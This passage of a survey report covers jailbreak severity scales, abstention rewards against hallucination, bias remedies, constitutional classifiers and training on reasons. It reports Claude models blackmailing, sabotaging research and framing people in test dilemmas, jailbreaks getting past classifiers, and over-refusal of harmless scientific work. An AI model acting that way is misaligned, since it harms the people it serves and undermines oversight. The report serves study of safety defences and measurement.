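| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, while the other two criteria describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak could be very easy to use but produce output that helps only beginner hackers.

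The four scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can't lower the level, but they can raise it, for example if a narrow, unreliable technique uncovered a critical flaw in software that millions of people use. But if capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

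This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a poor measure of overall danger. Suppose a competitor releases a model as good at hacking as Fable 5, with hardly any safeguards. Jailbreaking Fable 5 would then give an attacker little new, so the jailbreak's severity score would fall, even though attackers in general would be better off. Conversely, if a developer's model pulls ahead of the rest, an old jailbreak that still works on it gets a higher severity score.

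The Amazon jailbreak would probably get level 0 on this scale if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. But Anthropic supplied that comparison and helped to write the scale after the dispute, so the rating wouldn't be an independent vindication. CNAS proposed four criteria in June, before the draft appeared. Three of them broadly match breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also through a long conversation or a task the model carries out as an agent. Depth seems worth including, because a real cyberattack usually takes many steps.

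On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed a system for rating jailbreaks. The system is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble three of the four criteria in Anthropic's draft.

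A common scale leaves open who should do the scoring. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors complain that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of what they find, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. They write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models before choosing a response. In June, that would have given the government an independent check on Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same.

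## Experiments with remedies

Most of the evidence so far comes from observing models as developers released them, so it is hard to tell the causes of a failure from things that merely accompany it. In a trial of a remedy, researchers change one thing and measure the failure again. If the failure becomes rarer, what they changed was probably contributing to it. If it returns in a new setting, the remedy worked only in the original one. But a remedy can also work without addressing the cause, so a filter that stops jailbreaks is weak evidence about why models are vulnerable to them.

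### Rewarding "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing to right-or-wrong grading. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TruthRL* by training two small open models with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores each one, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. One version of each model earned +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Another version was scored the same way, except that "I don't know" earned 0.

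Suppose a model writes four answers, three wrong and one "I don't know". Under the right-or-wrong reward all four score −1, so the model learns nothing. If abstaining instead earns the neutral reward of 0, the average is −0.75, so "I don't know" scores above average and becomes more likely. If two answers are right, one is wrong and one is "I don't know", the average is 0.25 and abstaining becomes less likely. The neutral reward therefore favours abstaining whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches a confidence target of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule.

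The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's average results on four sets of factual questions, as shares of all questions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Neutral reward for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two trained versions differ only in the reward, so their results are strong evidence that right-or-wrong grading causes guessing, at least in small models. The neutral-reward version gave 5.7 percentage points fewer correct answers than the right-or-wrong version, but also 42.8 points fewer wrong ones. On AA-Omniscience's definition, which excludes correct answers from the total, the hallucination rate fell from about 78% in the released model to 30% in the neutral-reward version.

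How a developer teaches abstention also matters. In one experiment, Wei, Yang and colleagues took the questions that Llama got wrong in all 256 attempts and trained it to copy "I don't know" as the answer. Llama then answered only 19.9% of questions correctly and still got 33.5% wrong.

Remedies have had much larger drawbacks in other trials. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two even smaller models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, and the researchers varied the reward for "I don't know".

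| Reward for "I don't know" | Qwen 3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained | Granite 3.3 2B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% |
| 0 | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% |
| 0.3 | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

It makes sense that Granite stopped answering, given its reward. Before training it got 46.8% of the questions right and 53.2% wrong, so answering everything would earn an average of −0.06, while answering nothing would earn 0.3. A model that can't tell which answers it knows does best by never answering. Qwen started at 67.5% correct and 32.5% wrong. At the highest reward, its correct answers fell by 19.5 percentage points and its wrong answers by 22.2, which is a poor tradeoff for most uses. The test had only about 100 questions, so each figure could be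 off by as much as 10 points.

*KARL* (2026) identifies another reason why models abstain too much. This kind of training rescales the rewards within each group of answers, so only their relative positions matter. In a group of wrong answers and "I don't know", a reward of −0.9 for abstaining pushes the model toward abstaining as strongly as a reward of 0 would. The model learns about abstaining mostly from such groups, so it can learn to decline questions it might have learned to answer.

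A single fixed reward also suits some users better than others. In *TIAR* (2026), Wu and others let the user set a risk level t between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a model with probability q of being right earns 2q − 1 on average by answering. It should therefore answer only when q is greater than t, as under Kalai and colleagues' rule. The drawback is that the user has to supply t.

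Abstention training may also fail to carry over from one kind of hallucination to another. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates falsehoods that draw on real knowledge of a subject from falsehoods with no such basis. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Andrej Karpathy, described earlier, looks like the first kind. The researchers trained models to decline 1,000 questions that had produced baseless falsehoods and to keep their correct answers to 1,000 others. The models then declined only 28% of the questions that produced knowledge-based falsehoods. Models trained on the knowledge-based kind instead declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. Abstention training may therefore work least well on subjects a model half knows, because the model's internal state resembles its state when it recalls a fact.

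### Supplying the missing fact

Search addresses a different cause of hallucination, gaps in the model's knowledge. Wei, Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment with retrieved documents added to each question. Without further training, Llama's correct answers rose from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 53.1% to 54.1%. The documents had mostly led Llama to attempt questions it had previously declined to answer. Qwen 2.5 7B, the other model in the study, gained more. Its correct answers rose from 22.7% to 38.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 46.5%.

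With documents and the neutral reward for abstaining, Llama answered 44.4% of questions correctly and 18.8% incorrectly. With documents and the right-or-wrong reward, it answered 52.2% correctly but 47.7% incorrectly. In these trials, documents mainly increased how many questions the model could answer, and the reward determined whether it abstained or guessed on the rest.

A chatbot that searches the web has a harder job, because it must choose its own queries and decide when it has found enough. On HalluHard, search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, but only to about 30%. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes training search agents to abstain as well, with a reward for abstaining that depends on the question. Before this training, the developer estimates the agent's chance p of answering each question correctly. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention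 1 − p, with an adjustment if the agent abstains too often or too rarely overall. On a question with p = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.8 and an attempt earns 0.2 on average. At p = 0.9, abstaining earns only 0.1, which should discourage the agent from abstaining on everything, as Granite learned to do.

### What Gemini 4 gave up

A leading commercial model shows a similar trade-off. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's model had a hallucination rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50% on the original AA-Omniscience questions. (The 4% mentioned earlier comes from the revised question set.) Compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 22% of all questions to 7.5%, and correct answers fell by 5 percentage points. Google had started from a very high rate, with TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reporting 91% for one of the company's earlier models.

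Argon scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's overall index, so general weakness is unlikely to explain the lost accuracy. More probably, Argon declines some questions on which its predecessor guessed and was sometimes right. Search can't be the explanation, since the test allows no tools. Abstention training would produce this pattern, but Google's method can't be determined from test scores alone, and Argon may also store fewer obscure facts.

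Argon's caution hardly changed its standing, with a net score of 42 against 43 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and about 19% wrongly. If the benchmark had counted only correct answers, Argon would have been 13 points behind.

### Correcting bias without reversing it

The simplest remedy for bias is to instruct the model to be fair. Every prompt in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment included this instruction, but racial gaps of up to 12 points still appeared once the prompts contained realistic detail. An instruction doesn't remove the model's associations, so other text in the prompt can undo the instruction's effect.

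Changes to training can go further, but they can also overcorrect. In Wang, Shen and Thaler's comparison, post-training increased the preference for women and Black candidates while a penalty for disability remained. A developer can easily cause overcorrection by measuring bias in only one direction. Suppose a model chooses between a Black and a White candidate in 100 matched pairs. Picking each 50 times would be even-handed, but a test that counts only decisions against Black candidates would give the model a better score if it picked the White candidate only 30 times. Developers should aim for a gap of zero and, as GPT-5.4 mini's results showed, also count how many pairs get different decisions.

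Balancing the training data should help most where the data are very uneven. A study by Kemmerzell and Schreiner, described in Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, fits this expectation, though it concerns photographs rather than text. They trained image classifiers on four collections of faces and tried changes to training meant to improve fairness. The changes worked only on the collection with the greatest demographic imbalance, and they made the classifiers less robust and harder to explain on all four. Text is harder to balance, because equal amounts of text about two groups can still describe one of them worse.

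Karvonen and Marks's edits to internal activity had the best results in hiring, with gaps below 2.5 points in every setting. The edits are also less likely to overcorrect, because they move every candidate to the same midpoint. However, the developer must know in advance which traits to neutralise and have access to the model's weights. The edits would also do harm where the trait matters, as a patient's sex does in many medical questions, so they suit a hiring tool better than a general chatbot.

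### Constitutional classifiers

The best-documented defence against jailbreaks is a set of classifiers that Anthropic trains from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed. The constitution permits help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not instructions for making chemical warfare agents. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how models write many training examples from these rules and developers add a large pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new danger appears, developers can change the rules and generate new examples.

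The system described in Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic reports that it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. A public contest to break the system produced one universal jailbreak. The announcement notes that an earlier prototype had withstood thousands of hours of expert attack but refused far too many requests, and that the cheaper update had shown similar strength only on machine-written tests.

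*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, whose classifier evaluates the answer together with the question because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. Evaluating both takes a lot of computation, so a probe that needs much less runs first. The probe is a simple formula that checks for signs of harm in the activations the model has already computed. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

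The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combined the two scores. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because each one triggers a second check rather than a refusal. The two parts tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a bypass counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

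| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Bypasses per 100,000 attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

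The final system is clearly cheaper, adding only about 1% to the cost of running a model, but whether it is more secure is less certain. Testers found only one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts. At the 2025 design's rate they would have found about four, though a result this low would still occur by chance roughly 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and some of the questions and prizes changed between tests.

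The size of the fall in over-refusal depends on the starting point. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. One refusal in 2,000 queries is a minor inconvenience for most people, but scientists are probably refused more often, since the probe on its own raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

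No tester in the 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system got full answers to all eight questions. But experts outside the prize programme had already found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools, and AISI's automated technique later got past Anthropic's classifiers on most of the requests that Zhu and colleagues tried. The classifiers make attacks harder but don't change the model's knowledge or its imperfect refusals. Where Anthropic blocked requests more cautiously, as it did with Fable 5, it also blocked much more harmless work.

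### When one remedy weakens another

According to the 2026 AI Index, recent studies found that training aimed at one dimension of responsible AI "consistently degraded others". Those studies support the claim less well than its wording suggests, and none trained a language model against hallucination, bias or jailbreaks.

In Kemmerzell and Schreiner's face classifiers, adding random noise during training to protect privacy reduced accuracy by up to 33 points and also reduced fairness. But training on more varied images improved robustness, accuracy and explainability, with only minor losses elsewhere. Wasif and colleagues studied hospitals and other institutions that train a shared model without pooling their data. Privacy noise reduced accuracy on Alzheimer's scans by 14.8 points and did the most harm to hospitals with little data. Encryption kept fairness steadier but took two to three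 times as much computation. Cecchini and colleagues compared 11 finished language models and found that the best one at avoiding toxic output was not the most accurate. This shows that models have different strengths, but not that improving one strength weakens another.

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers found a direction in Llama 3 8B's activity that made it hallucinate more, then shifted the activity in the opposite direction. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and AdvBench contains harmful requests that a model should refuse.

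| Strength of the push towards truth | Correct on TruthfulQA | Harmful requests answered on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

In one experiment, a model became more accurate but much easier to misuse. Two published methods for improving truthfulness had the same side effect. Mahmoud and colleagues traced this side effect to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. Some heads contributed to both hallucination and refusal, and disabling 20 of them made the model comply with many more harmful requests.

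This is an old, small model, and the large effects required a strong intervention. The result may also depend on how truthfulness is defined. Mahmoud and colleagues define it partly as not withholding relevant information, so their remedy may have made the model more forthcoming in general. Training a model to say "I don't know" encourages it to hold back, and might not weaken refusals at all. The same researchers also kept most refusals intact by protecting the directions involved in refusal during later training, so the conflict isn't inevitable.

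### Training on cases and training on reasons

A remedy may help a model pass the test used to evaluate it without fixing the wider problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared narrow and broad remedies for a different problem. Older Claude models acting as agents in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime.

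Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas very similar to those in the test, with example answers in which the assistant behaved well. Misconduct on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Example answers that also discussed the ethics of the choice worked better, reducing misconduct to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct in separate, broader audits.

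In another set of examples, the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. A model trained on three million tokens of this text did as well on the test as one trained on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and it did better in the broader audits. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%.

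Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use. Adding descriptions of tools to those chats made later training work slightly faster, even though the model never needed the tools. This fits the idea of mismatched generalisation, in which safety training covers a narrower range of situations than the model's abilities do. It also suggests why patching known jailbreaks one at a time leaves others usable, although Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault such as a specific jailbreak.

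### Which remedies reach the cause

Rewarding abstention removes one cause of hallucination, the incentive to guess, and search removes another when it finds a reliable source. Rewarding abstention can also reduce the number of correct answers. The size of the loss depends on how well the model can identify which questions it can answer, which may be why Llama lost about 1 point in one trial and Qwen nearly 20 in another. Post-training against bias has often shifted the error to another group or to a trait the developer wasn't checking. Editing a model's internal activity comes closer to removing the cause of bias, but only for traits that someone has thought to look for.

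Constitutional classifiers make models safer but also block some legitimate requests. The evidence that their developers have reduced this overblocking is stronger than the evidence that they have reduced bypasses. Training models on the reasons for good behavior has the best evidence of carrying over to new situations. But Kutasov and colleagues tested it on blackmail and sabotage, where a model can work out the right action from principles. It might help with jailbreaks for the same reason, but a model that hallucinates a stranger's birthday can't work out the correct date from principles.
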